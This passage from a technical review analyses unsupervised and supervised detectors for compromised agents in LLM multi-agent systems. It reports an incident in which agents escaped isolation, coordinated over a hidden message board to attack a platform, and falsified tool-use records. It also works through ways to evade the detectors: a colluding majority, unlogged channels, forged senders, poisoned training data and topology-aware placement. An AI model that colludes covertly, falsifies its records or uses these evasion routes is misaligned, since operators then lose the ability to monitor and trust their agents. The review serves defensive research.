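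BlindGuard starts with one Sentence-BERT embedding x for each agent's response. It then describes the agent at three levels and combines them:

$$z_i = g_\theta\Big(x_i\ \Big\|\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} \hat{A}_{ij}\,x_j\ \Big\|\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} x_k\Big)$$

The double bars join three vectors end to end: the agent's own text, a weighted sum over its neighbours' texts and the average over all N agents. The function g is a small neural network without message passing. The average is the same for every agent, so it cannot distinguish two agents by itself. It gives the network a reference point, because colluding agents may agree with one another and still differ from the team as a whole.

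Training uses only conversations without an attack, so BlindGuard has to make its own anomalies. It picks some agents at random and adds noise to their embeddings:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\|x_i\|\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\|\epsilon_i\|}$$

Here ε is a vector of random numbers, and dividing it by its length leaves only a random direction. The factor α sets the size of the noise relative to the original vector and equals 0.8 in the experiments. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is about 0.78. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

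BlindGuard then trains g with a contrastive loss, which makes the outputs of normal agents similar to one another and different from those of corrupted agents. The loss also moves the corrupted agents' outputs closer together. BlindGuard uses this loss instead of training an ordinary classifier because a classifier might learn to recognise the artificial noise and little else.

After training, the anomaly score of an agent is its average similarity to all agents with the sign reversed:

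$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

If three of eight agents are attackers, and similarity is 1 between agents of the same kind and 0 between agents of different kinds, each harmless agent scores −5/8 and each attacker scores −3/8, so the attackers rank highest. With five attackers, the harmless agents would rank highest.

Random noise is a crude substitute for an attack. Replacing "Mercury" with "Venus" in a sentence moves its embedding towards that of another meaningful sentence, whereas random noise probably produces a vector that no sentence would have. In response to this objection, an appendix to *BlindGuard* states that the method relies on directions informed by meaning, not on equally distributed noise. The published formula contradicts that, because it draws every direction with equal probability.

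Another ablation removed the trained network and applied the same similarity score to the raw Sentence-BERT embeddings. For memory attacks on CSQA, the average AUROC was 0.73 without the network and 0.75 with the full method. For prompt injection, training raised the average from 0.70 to 0.79, although the raw embeddings did slightly better in random graphs.

### How XG-Guard combines sentences and words

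A single embedding of a long response can obscure a short harmful instruction. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore embeds both the whole response and each token (a word or piece of a word). A graph network adds information from neighbouring agents to both kinds of embedding, while a direct connection preserves the agent's own embeddings.

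At each level, XG-Guard averages the vectors of all agents to get the theme of the conversation. An agent's anomaly score is its distance from the theme, and its token-level score is the average distance of its tokens. To combine the two, XG-Guard first rescales them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then calculates

$$s = \hat{s}^{\,sent} + \text{Cov}\big(\hat{s}^{\,sent}, \hat{s}^{\,tok}\big)\,\hat{s}^{\,tok}$$

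The covariance is positive when the two levels tend to rank the agents alike and negative when they tend to rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that among four agents, the sentence level gives agent 2 a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58, while the token level gives the same scores with opposite signs. A simple average would be 0 for every agent. The covariance here is −1, which flips the signs of the token scores and gives agent 2 a total of 3.46.

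XG-Guard needs this correction because suspicious words can dominate the token-level theme, leaving the attackers closest to it. But the correction always treats the sentence-level scores as right. If the token level were right in the example and the sentence level wrong, XG-Guard would flip the correct scores, making both levels wrong.

During training, XG-Guard compares each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another conversation picked at random. The mismatched pairs serve as simulated attacks, so they represent only agents that talk about the wrong subject. An agent that wrongly argues for Venus in a quiz about planets is still on topic. The mismatched pairs also get at most one ten-thousandth of the weight of the matching pairs in the loss.

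In the ablations under tool attacks, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the full system, 0.91 with sentence scores only, and 0.48 with a simple average of sentence and token scores. Adding token scores without the correction was therefore much worse than leaving them out.

### What XG-Guard's explanations show

XG-Guard explains a flag by colouring the agent's tokens. Each token's score is its distance from the token-level theme, multiplied by the same covariance. In the published examples, the highlighted phrases include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". From these, an operator can see that one agent was pressing others to believe it and another was looking for private data.

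Some punctuation marks also get high scores because the text encoder mixes information from the surrounding words into every token. For example, a comma can score high when it is next to a suspicious phrase.

The colours show which words drove the score, which may not be the words that are false or harmful. When the covariance is negative, the formula gives the highest scores to the words closest to the theme. The result for the simple average suggests that the covariance is often negative under tool attacks. The phrase about accuracy may also reflect the experimenters' instructions, which told the planted attackers to persuade. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* presents these examples without measuring whether the highlighted words are the right ones or whether they help people judge an alarm.

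### Detection results with and without labels

Both unsupervised methods were tested on the same kinds of attack as G-Safeguard, with GPT-4o-mini agents and three planted attackers per team. The table gives each method's AUROC from its own paper, averaged over chains, trees, stars and random graphs. It also gives the same paper's result for G-Safeguard, which was trained on labeled attacks.

| Attack | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard beside it | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard beside it |
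|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tool attack | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Labels clearly helped when the test attacks resembled the training attacks. XG-Guard came close to the supervised method, G-Safeguard, on four of the six tests, and BlindGuard did on none. Both papers overstate their results a little. *BlindGuard* claims performance comparable to the supervised method in most cases, with an AUROC above 0.80, but only 11 of its 24 AUROC values exceed 0.80. *XG-Guard* claims an AUROC above 0.90 in every setting, but for prompt injection on CSQA it was 0.87 in chains and just under 0.90 in trees.

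Nearly all of BlindGuard's AUROC values fit 60 episodes with eight agents each, if AUROC was calculated only from which three agents were flagged, not from the full ranking. AUROC would then equal 0.2 plus 0.8 times the share of attackers found, so under prompt injection BlindGuard would have found about 74% of the attackers on CSQA and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 37.5% for random choice. Flagging exactly three agents also relies on knowing the number of attackers.

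Finding only some of the attackers still limited the damage. Under memory attacks on CSQA, BlindGuard lowered the average ASR from about 25% to 8%, while G-Safeguard lowered it to 5%. A poor detector can increase the damage. In XG-Guard's version of this test, three general-purpose graph anomaly detectors raised the ASR from 21–28% to 38–49%. Their AUROC was 0.27–0.60, so they often cut off harmless agents and left attackers connected.

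A network trained without attack labels may still have settings that were chosen using them. BlindGuard's chosen noise level of 0.8 was also the best of five values on two attack tests. XG-Guard used a different learning rate or weight for mismatched themes depending on the attack test. An operator facing an unknown attack has no such results to use when choosing settings.

### New attacks and judges that supply labels

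BlindGuard, XG-Guard and GUARDIAN all assume that a harmful agent differs from its peers. XG-Guard expects most agents to be harmless, which makes the group average a usable standard. The argument for relying on this assumption is that labeled attacks are hard to collect because real attacks are rare and disguised, and a new kind of attack has no labels when it first appears.

*BlindGuard* supports this case. A G-Safeguard model trained on prompt injection averaged an AUROC of only 0.61 on memory attacks, even though the questions again came from CSQA. It had reached 0.95 when trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. BlindGuard scored 0.76 on the same test, about the same as before, because it doesn't need attack examples for training.

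*BlindGuard* describes a failure that shows the usual weakness of anomaly detection. The agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would need to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged some honest agents because they did the calculation in an unusual format or added an assumption of their own. It also missed some attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible doubts, for example that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway.

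Scores that depend on the rest of the group also make it hard to set a threshold. Yu and colleagues, who developed a competing system, set BlindGuard's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but it blocked 12% to 30% of harmless episodes on general tasks. They also found that both unsupervised methods perform poorly on organic unsafe episodes, where the agents may all go wrong together.

Their main reply to the case for unsupervised detection is that labels already exist. In their setting, a judge already checks every episode, so producing labels takes no extra work, and a detector that ignores the judge's verdicts is less accurate than it could be. A detector trained on those verdicts is still useful alongside the judge because it can check an answer before release, while the judge needs the record of the whole episode.

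This reply depends on the quality of the judge. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the Agent-SafetyBench episodes independently and report a kappa of 0.38 to 0.43. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If both judges called half of the episodes unsafe, a kappa of 0.4 would mean they disagreed on 30% of them. The guards ranked the same with either judge, which suggests the comparison between guards is more reliable than the individual labels.

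Errors of this size also limit how well an AUROC can measure a detector's accuracy. If the two judges were wrong equally often and independently of each other, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. Even a detector that was always right would then have an AUROC of only about 0.82 when scored against either judge's verdicts. And because FGLGuard copies the verdict to every agent, one wrong judgement gives all four agents in a team of four the wrong episode label.

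Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many episodes, but consistent ones do not. If the judge misses a new kind of attack, it labels those episodes safe, and the detector learns to give them low scores. A test based on the same judge would count those scores as correct. Unsupervised detectors such as BlindGuard and XG-Guard are meant for attacks that arrive before anyone can label them, and they could still flag the attacker if its messages stood out from the others.

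## How many compromised agents do the models assume?

BlindGuard and XG-Guard flag agents that differ from the rest of the team, so they depend on most agents being harmless. Whether most agents are harmless depends on the attacker budget, the limit on what an attacker controls. Papers on these detectors usually give only one part of that budget, the number of compromised agents, which is typically three out of eight or one out of four in the tests.

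### The parts of an attacker budget

Models with the same number of seed attackers can still differ in when and how those attackers act. The attackers may be present from the start or join later, and they may attack in every round or only once. They may share a plan, alter messages or edges between other agents, or tamper with the detector's training data.

For prompt injection, Wang and colleagues put the malicious instructions in the attackers' system prompts, so the attackers are fixed from the start and can act in every round. For GUARDIAN, Zhou and colleagues compromise one randomly chosen agent in the first round. One INFA-GUARD test limits the attack to a single round. The sleeper agents in the DynaTrust tests are compromised from the start but attack only later.

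Attackers can agree without coordinating if they are all told to defend the same supplied answer, as on CSQA and MMLU. On GSM8K, they are told to contradict the other agents, which gives them no common position. BlindGuard also tests attackers that deliberately divide up their roles.

An attacker can do harm without compromising any agent. In another GUARDIAN test, Zhou and colleagues altered every message that one agent received between rounds 1 and 2. If four agents all read one another, that is three messages, as many as one compromised agent sends in a round. This attack sends all three false messages to one agent and leaves the messages its teammates receive intact, whereas a compromised agent sends one false message to each teammate, who also receives two honest ones.

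Undefended debates gave the right answer 50.3% of the time without an attack, 41.3% with one compromised agent and 45.0% with altered messages, averaged over three datasets and three language models. The comparison is rough because the debates with altered messages ran for three rounds and the others for two. Altering messages differs from altering edges, and none of the papers on G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN, BlindGuard and XG-Guard describes an attacker who adds or removes edges.

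These four papers also do not test an attacker who poisons the training data. BlindGuard and XG-Guard train on conversations assumed to be free of attacks, so an unnoticed attacker in those conversations could lead them to classify harmful behaviour as normal. BlindGuard needs little training data, so a few contaminated conversations could make up a large share of it. GUARDIAN trains on the conversation it is protecting, so an attacker supplies training data by taking part.

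### Why a limit on changes doesn't suit free text

Earlier research on attacks against graph networks used a budget that was easier to count. Nettack, an attack published by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann in 2018, changes a few edges and node features to make a graph network misclassify a chosen node. It keeps the total number of changes below a limit Δ:

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|+\sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|\le\Delta$$

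Here A is the original adjacency matrix, X is the table of node features, and A′ and X′ are the altered versions. All entries are 0 or 1, so each change counts as one unit. In a citation network whose features record which words a paper contains, adding one citation or one word counts as one unit.

Counting changed features is a poor way to measure an attack when the attacker writes free text, because changing one word can shift nearly all of the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. The number of changed words doesn't show how much the meaning changed, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Counting messages is no better, because one message can contain a typing error or a long false argument.

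The attack also affects text that other agents write. In the quiz, six of the twelve texts argue for Venus. Agent 2, the attacker, writes three of them, and agents 3 and 4 write the other three. A limit on the attacker's own messages therefore doesn't limit how many node features change.

Of these detectors, BlindGuard comes closest to fixing the size of the change, because it trains on artificial noise that shifts an embedding by 80% of its length. With this setting, its AUROC for prompt injection on CSQA in random topologies was 0.75, compared with 0.52 when the noise was 3% of the length and 0.63 when it was ten times the length. The noise level sets the size of the deviation only in training, and an attacker can write text that is closer to normal.

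### The set of affected agents

A few seed attackers can mislead many others. Wang and colleagues assume that the set of affected agents only grows:

$$V^{(0)}\subseteq V^{(1)}\subseteq\cdots\subseteq V^{(t)}$$

where V with the index t is the set of affected agents in round t, including those misled by others. For GUARDIAN, Zhou and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the number of agents with errors never falls. This would allow one agent to recover while another goes wrong.

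In practice, honest agents can persuade a misled agent to return to the right answer. INFA-GUARD and PropGuard rely on this recovery after they correct a message. The share of wrong answers fell in some of Wang and colleagues' GSM8K tests without a defense, though part of that decline may come from agents correcting ordinary mistakes.

The assumption is still a sensible worst case, and Wang and colleagues use it to justify checking the agents after every round. But if an agent recovers, G-Safeguard's node feature still includes the agent's earlier false answers.

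### How many attackers the tests used

| Detector and test | Agents | Seed attackers | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, main tests | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| G-Safeguard, larger teams | 20, 35, 50, 65 or 80 | not stated | not stated |
| GUARDIAN, compromised agent | 4 | 1 | random |
| GUARDIAN, altered messages | 4 | 0 | messages to one agent |
| GUARDIAN, different team sizes | 3 to 7 | 0 | none |
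| BlindGuard, main tests | 8 (inferred) | 3 | not stated |
| BlindGuard, larger teams | 20 or 50 | 3 | not stated |
| XG-Guard | 8 (inferred) | 3 (inferred) | not stated |

The inferred numbers are those that fit the published AUROC values. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* states only that XG-Guard flags three agents and that the tests follow earlier settings. *BlindGuard* attributes its choice of three attackers to G-Safeguard, but in the G-Safeguard paper, Wang and colleagues write only that "certain agents" were attackers. The two published PropGuard examples also have three attackers among eight agents.

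Three attackers can pose very different threats depending on their positions. In a chain of eight agents, three attackers at the beginning can reach all five honest agents, while three at the end can reach none of them. An average over unspecified positions may hide this difference.

### Why half the team is a limit

A simple model shows what happens as the number of attackers grows. Suppose that n agents each have a position, such as an embedding of their answer. The honest agents are all at h, and k attackers are all at a. The group mean is

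$$m=h+\frac{k}{n}(a-h)$$

If d is the distance between h and a, the distances from the mean are

$$\|a-m\|=\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)d,\qquad \|h-m\|=\frac{k}{n}\,d$$

With d = 1 and a team of eight, this gives:

| Attackers | Each attacker's distance | Each honest agent's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

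Among eight agents, a detector that scores distance from the mean ranks three attackers correctly. It can't separate four attackers from four honest agents, and with five attackers it ranks the honest agents as the most suspicious. The distance d multiplies both groups' scores, so a more extreme lie doesn't change the ranking.

Infected agents also count towards this limit. If three attackers in a team of eight persuade one honest agent, each side has four agents. In BlindGuard's star-topology tests with prompt injection on CSQA, half of the honest agents in undefended teams were wrong after three rounds. Together with the three attackers, that is about 5.5 of the eight agents, though the wrong agents may not all have given the attackers' answer. BlindGuard starts checking after the agents' first responses, before the false answer can spread.

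The limit applies to attackers who agree with one another. Suppose instead that each attacker is at distance 1 from the honest agents, in a direction perpendicular to those of the other attackers. With five attackers among eight agents, each attacker is 0.91 from the mean and each honest agent is 0.28 from it, so the attackers still stand out. In this model, five attackers who disagree with one another are therefore easier to find than four who agree.

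Results do not always fit this simple picture. BlindGuard had its lowest average AUROC on GSM8K, where the attackers had no shared answer to argue for. Honest agents may solve and word a math problem differently from one another, which makes attackers harder to pick out.

### Detectors with the same limit

XG-Guard matches the model most closely because it scores each agent by its distance from the average of all agents. If attackers are the majority and share a position, honest agents can get higher sentence-level suspicion scores than the attackers, and XG-Guard's correction then carries this error over to the token-level scores.

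BlindGuard uses average similarity instead of distance, but this gives the same ranking. If z is an agent's output vector scaled to length 1, m is the mean of these vectors and s is BlindGuard's anomaly score, then s = −z · m and

$$\|z_i-m\|^2=1+\|m\|^2+2s_i$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every agent, so a higher anomaly score always means a greater distance from the mean. Training can change the vectors the network gives honest agents and attackers, but if all honest agents share one vector and all attackers share another, the ranking still reverses once attackers make up more than half the team. This limit is less exact in sparse graphs, where agents on the same side have different neighbours and may get different vectors.

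GUARDIAN behaves similarly if it produces the same reconstruction for every agent. If one attacker among four agents misleads one teammate, two agents have the false answer and two have the correct one, so their reconstruction errors are tied. GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent in each round, so the outcome can depend on which agent it removes first. Removing an agent with the correct answer leaves the other outnumbered, and that agent may be removed next, while removing one with the false answer gives the agents with the correct answer a majority.

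### Why supervised detectors can differ

A supervised detector such as G-Safeguard doesn't have to treat the majority as normal. In the simple model, it can learn from training labels that position a belongs to attackers and position h to honest agents. A classifier with a boundary halfway between them would flag five attackers out of eight as easily as one. G-Safeguard can use an agent's position in this way because its formula keeps each agent's own vector as a separate input.

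This works only if the attackers' text is recognisable on its own. A false answer to a new question may be written in the same style as a true one, and the network may then learn that attackers usually disagree with most of their neighbours. That rule fails when most agents are malicious, just as an unsupervised detector does. If every training team also had the same share of attackers, the network's predictions could be biased toward that share.

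### Changing the number of attackers

None of the four papers in the table reports a test that keeps the team size fixed and varies the number of seed attackers. The GUARDIAN tests with three to seven agents measured only how the agents' own hallucinations spread. *BlindGuard* states that every test scenario had exactly three attackers, so its tests with larger teams reduced the attackers' share. The results for memory attacks on PoisonRAG were:

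| Agents | Seed attackers' share | ASR without defence, round 3 | Attackers and wrong agents together | ASR with BlindGuard, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | 22.8% | 52% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 15% | 29.5% | 40% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 6% | 20.9% | 26% | 3.8% |

The first row is an average over four topologies, and the paper doesn't give the topology for the larger teams. The fourth column assumes that the ASR counts only the honest agents. The published percentages support this, since all six for 20 agents are consistent with 17 honest agents per team and all six for 50 agents are consistent with 47. BlindGuard lowered the ASR at every size, but the larger teams were further from a malicious majority. These results don't show how well BlindGuard would work if the number of attackers grew with the team.

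In the main tests, BlindGuard also flags the three highest-scoring agents every time. With one attacker among eight agents, this would flag at least two of the seven harmless ones. With five attackers, at least two attackers would remain connected, and a team with no attackers would still lose three agents' contributions. *BlindGuard* defends the fixed number by arguing that some competing detectors give nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold could cut off all communication.

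In a supplementary test, BlindGuard used a threshold of 0.5 instead of flagging a fixed number of agents. Averaged over prompt injection and memory attacks on CSQA in four topologies, the ASR was 33.3% without a defence, 18.4% with the threshold and 16.5% when BlindGuard flagged exactly three agents. Knowing the number of compromised agents helped most against memory attacks in star and random topologies, where the ASR was about 6 points lower than with the threshold.

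The threshold doesn't fit the published scoring formula. With three attackers among eight agents, attackers with identical output vectors can score at most 0.25, even if those vectors point exactly opposite to the honest agents' vectors. The software probably rescales the scores first, but the paper doesn't describe how. All of these episodes also had three attackers, so the test doesn't show whether the same threshold would work with one attacker or five.

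## What do the models assume about who knows the topology?

G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN, FGLGuard and PropGuard all assume that the defender knows exactly which agents talk to one another, even if it doesn't know how many of them an attacker controls. Their detectors receive the true adjacency matrix and the text of every message. Most of the papers don't specify what the attacker knows about the topology, although that knowledge helps an attacker decide which agent to target.

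### What the detectors receive

The four systems define an arrow differently, so they need different records:

| System | An arrow from agent i to agent j means that | Texts the detector reads |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | i has sent j a message | all agents' outputs |
| GUARDIAN | j read i's response from the previous round | all agents' responses |
| FGLGuard | the system delivers i's messages to j | outputs, including proposed tool calls and the final answer |
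| PropGuard | j used i's message in its next update | responses, received messages, memories and tool outputs |

An operator can take the permitted channels from the system's configuration, but only a log shows whether a message arrived, and neither record directly shows whether the receiver used it. A graph of permitted channels can therefore include arrows for channels that carried no messages. FGLGuard gives each agent the highest score among itself and its senders, so every extra arrow adds a chance of a false alarm.

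Yu and colleagues designed FGLGuard for organisations that cannot share their records, but assume that each organisation holds complete communication graphs. Their setting does not cover a team whose agents belong to several organisations, each of which might record only part of the graph.

### A missing arrow

In the quiz, agent 4 receives Mercury (0) from agent 1 and Venus (1) from agent 3. With attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, FGLGuard's equations gave agent 4 a risk score of 0.62 in the earlier example. Suppose now that the adjacency matrix lacks the arrow from agent 3 to agent 4. The sum then includes only agent 1, whose weight rises to 1:

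$$1 \times 0 = 0, \qquad \sigma(2 \times 0 - 1) = 0.27$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the guard would release an answer it would otherwise have blocked. The attention weights add up to 1 however many senders there are, so a missing sender can't be detected from them. If the matrix instead lacked the arrow from agent 1, agent 3 would get the full weight and the score would rise to 0.73. A missing arrow can therefore hide an attack or raise a false alarm, depending on whose message it carried.

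These figures leave out self-loops. With self-loops, the detector would also use agent 4's own text, so it could still react once agent 4 argued for Venus, but the false answer would already have spread by then.

PropGuard depends on arrows to trace an attack back to its source. If the graph includes the arrow from agent 2 to agent 3, agent 2's first false message is one step from agent 3's first false answer. Without that arrow, the shortest route from that answer to any of agent 2's texts is three steps long, through agents 4 and 1. Agent 3's answer would also have no harmful text leading into it, so PropGuard would treat it as a separate source.

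A missing edge also weakens the response to an attack. G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, cuts a flagged agent's outgoing edges, but it cannot cut a channel that is missing from the graph.

### Unlogged channels and forged senders

When only the arrow is missing, the detector still has the sender's text. An unlogged channel hides both. Suppose agent 2 answers Mercury in every logged message but argues for Venus in private messages to agent 3. The log then looks like this:

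| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| 2 (seed attacker) | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| 3 | Mercury | Venus | Venus |
| 4 | Mercury | Mercury | Venus |

Nothing in these answers distinguishes agent 2 from agent 1, and agent 3 appears to have started the error. Removing agent 3 would protect agent 4 but leave the attacker in place. INFA-GUARD could make matters worse by replacing agent 3 with a copy of the agent that looks least suspicious, which in this log could be agent 2.

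Forging a message's sender shifts suspicion to an innocent agent. Suppose agent 2 sends its false message to agent 3 under agent 1's name. The argument for Venus then becomes part of agent 1's node feature. If G-Safeguard flags agent 1 after the first round, it cuts agent 1's arrows to agents 2 and 4, even though agent 1 is the only agent that would have kept giving the right answer. In the third round, agent 4 receives messages only from agent 3, which has already switched to Venus.

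Checking identities before delivering messages would address forgery directly. AgentSafe, one of the defences that Yan and colleagues compared with PropGuard, checks permissions for communication and memory, partly to prevent impersonation. In a chain, it lowered the success rate of tool attacks from 44.0% to 10.0%. For prompt injection on CSQA, however, the success rate was 52.3% with AgentSafe and 52.0% without a defence. None of the attacks in this comparison used forged senders, so the figures don't measure protection against forgery. They do suggest that access control does little against a false argument from an agent with permission to send it.

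### Hidden channels in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also used smaller boards, and a small fraction of their communication was missing from the investigators' data. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified parts of their tool-use records, though only on a small scale. A graph of permitted channels would have had about 1,200 nodes and no edges, so a graph neural network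 using it would have had to score each agent from its own text alone.

Similar channels may exist elsewhere. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a preliminary analysis by collusion.wiki, describes an apparently separate incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. The analysts believe the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

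Even a fully logged message board is difficult to represent as a communication graph. If each of 1,200 agents read every other agent's posts, the graph would need 1,438,800 arrows. Treating the board as one extra node would reduce this to 2,400, one to the board and one back for each agent. But plain averaging at that node would mix all the posts into one vector and give each agent a weight of 1/1,200. A two-layer network would also need both layers to pass information from a writer to a reader. To keep each agent's influence separate, the operator would need to know who read which post.

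### Training on one topology and testing on another

Yu and colleagues tested how FGLGuard copes with a known but unfamiliar topology. They ran the same 2,000 Agent-SafetyBench tasks with four agents in each of four topologies, trained one detector per topology, and tested every detector on 400 held-out tasks in each. The table gives the AUROC:

| Trained on | Random | Chain | Tree | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
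| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |

A detector trained on random graphs reached an AUROC of 0.804 to 0.849 on fixed topologies, only 0.03 to 0.06 below detectors trained on the matching topology. Detectors trained on fixed topologies reached 0.559 to 0.596 on random graphs, not far above chance. The detector trained on random graphs also scored lowest on random graphs, so the change in topology is not the only reason they are difficult.

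Each value comes from a single training run. With 400 test episodes, an AUROC near 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the order of the three fixed topologies in the first column means little. The gap between those three values and 0.704 is probably too large for sampling error alone to explain.

Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to differences in content, not in the shape of the graph, because detectors transferred easily between chains, trees and stars. But all three topologies connect every agent, while sparse random graphs often leave some unconnected. If each of the 12 possible arrows among four agents is present with probability 0.2, the density Yu and colleagues give, the average graph has 2.4 arrows. The agent that delivers the final answer then receives no messages from the other agents in 51% of graphs.

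This could explain why transfer worked in only one direction. A detector trained on chains may learn to rely on text from earlier agents, which is often missing in a sparse random graph. A detector trained on random graphs has seen final agents both with and without senders. The experiment does not test this explanation. The agents' texts also changed with the topology, because what an agent writes depends on what it reads. A cleaner test would keep the texts fixed and change only the adjacency matrix. It would also measure how much detection worsens when an edge is missing.

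Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on random graphs of five densities, which resembles the more successful direction. They infer from their results that the detector should also handle constantly changing topologies. Their tests on chains, trees, stars, random graphs and larger teams make this plausible, but they did not test one directly.

### Three agents are harder to judge than four

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from three to eight, rerunning all the tasks and retraining the detector at each size. The last two columns below are calculated, again assuming that each arrow is present independently with probability 0.2.

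| Agents | AUROC | Average number of arrows | Chance that the final agent has no sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.550 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.726 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.693 | 4.0 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.775 | 6.0 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.770 | 8.4 | 26% |
| 8 | 0.784 | 11.2 | 21% |

The isolation of the final agent probably explains only part of the jump from 0.550 to 0.726, though Yu and colleagues give it as a reason for the poor result with three agents. If a detector gave all final agents without senders the same middling score and judged all others perfectly, its AUROC would be 1 − q²/2, where q is the share of final agents without senders. This gives 0.80 for three agents and 0.87 for four, a rise of only 0.07.

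Larger teams also supply more training examples because FGLGuard learns from every agent in an episode. A team of eight provides 2.7 times as many labelled nodes per episode as a team of three. Agents may also behave differently in larger teams, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Because of the retraining, these results don't show how a detector trained at one size performs at another. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence, because they tested G-Safeguard with 20 to 80 agents without retraining it. After three rounds, the attack success rate was between 23% and 51% without the guard and between 0% and 12% with it. Both maximums came from the team of 65, where about 7% to 10% of agents were already wrong before the guard could intervene. The guard's benefit did not shrink steadily as teams grew.

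### What the attacker knows

In PropGuard, Yan and colleagues let an attacker compromise "a subset of agents" but don't state whether the attacker knows how the agents are connected or can choose which ones to compromise. Wang and colleagues don't specify this for G-Safeguard either. In GUARDIAN, Zhou and colleagues pick the compromised agent at random, which amounts to modeling an attacker who ignores the topology.

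In the Agent-SafetyBench tests of FGLGuard, all agents receive the same prompt, which describes them as members of an anonymous team. These episodes have no planted attacker, so they don't test what an attacker could gain by choosing its position in the graph.

A compromised agent usually knows something about the topology even if nobody tells it, because it sees which agents send it messages. Several compromised agents could combine what they learn, but they may still not know who reads their messages or which agent delivers the final answer.

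*Tipping the Dominos* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the topology but cannot read or alter messages between agents, impersonate an agent, or access its memory. The attacker can only place content where an agent will encounter it, for example on a web page. The researchers justify assuming that the attacker knows the topology because many multi-agent frameworks are open source, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct a system's structure by getting it to reveal its prompts. Their topology-aware attack, TOMA, succeeded in 40% to 78% of cases across three multi-agent systems. Those rates are for the complete attack, so they don't show how much knowing the topology helped.

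### Why random placement can understate the risk

Let ASR(v) be the attack success rate when the attacker controls agent v. Random placement among n agents measures the average, while an attacker who knows the best position and can reach it achieves the maximum:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \text{ASR}(v) \;\le\; \max_v \text{ASR}(v)$$

The difference can be large in a star. Suppose that the central agent of eight exchanges messages with the other seven, and that a false message convinces each honest receiver with a probability of 30%. An attacker at the centre misleads 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 agents on average. An attacker on the outside must first convince the central agent, which may then convince the other six:

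$$0.3 + 0.3 \times 6 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

A randomly placed attacker misleads 1.0 agents on average, less than half as many as an attacker at the centre. Testing with random placement would therefore understate the risk to this system from an attacker who can choose the central agent.

An attacker's best position also depends on the goal. In the quiz, agent 1 can reach all three other agents, directly or through others, so it is the best choice for spreading an error. An attacker who only wants a wrong final answer would choose agent 4, which delivers that answer even though it sends no messages to other agents.

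Placing attackers at random can also overstate the risk. Liang and colleagues point out that the agents that control critical resources rarely deal with the outside world and usually have stricter protection. Many of the most damaging channels in MESA's tests were likewise hard for outsiders to reach. A realistic test would place attackers at the agents that handle web pages, documents or customer messages, and report the result for each position separately.

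Placing the attacker at random helps in training, because a detector trained with the attacker always in the same position may learn the position instead of the behaviour. Testing can still use chosen positions.

An operator could also change the connections frequently, so that an attacker's knowledge of them goes out of date. This might make detection harder, judging by FGLGuard's lower AUROC on random graphs. Some of that difference may come from how sparse those graphs were, so a changing topology that keeps every agent connected might hurt detection less.

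## How well do the detectors work on traffic they were not trained on?

G-Safeguard worked well on teams larger than those it was trained on, and with most other language models. Detection was much worse when the type of attack changed, or when the agents went wrong without a planted attacker.

### Larger teams and other language models

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents, then ran it on larger teams. The table gives the agent-level attack success rate (ASR) under prompt injection for the larger teams, in percent.

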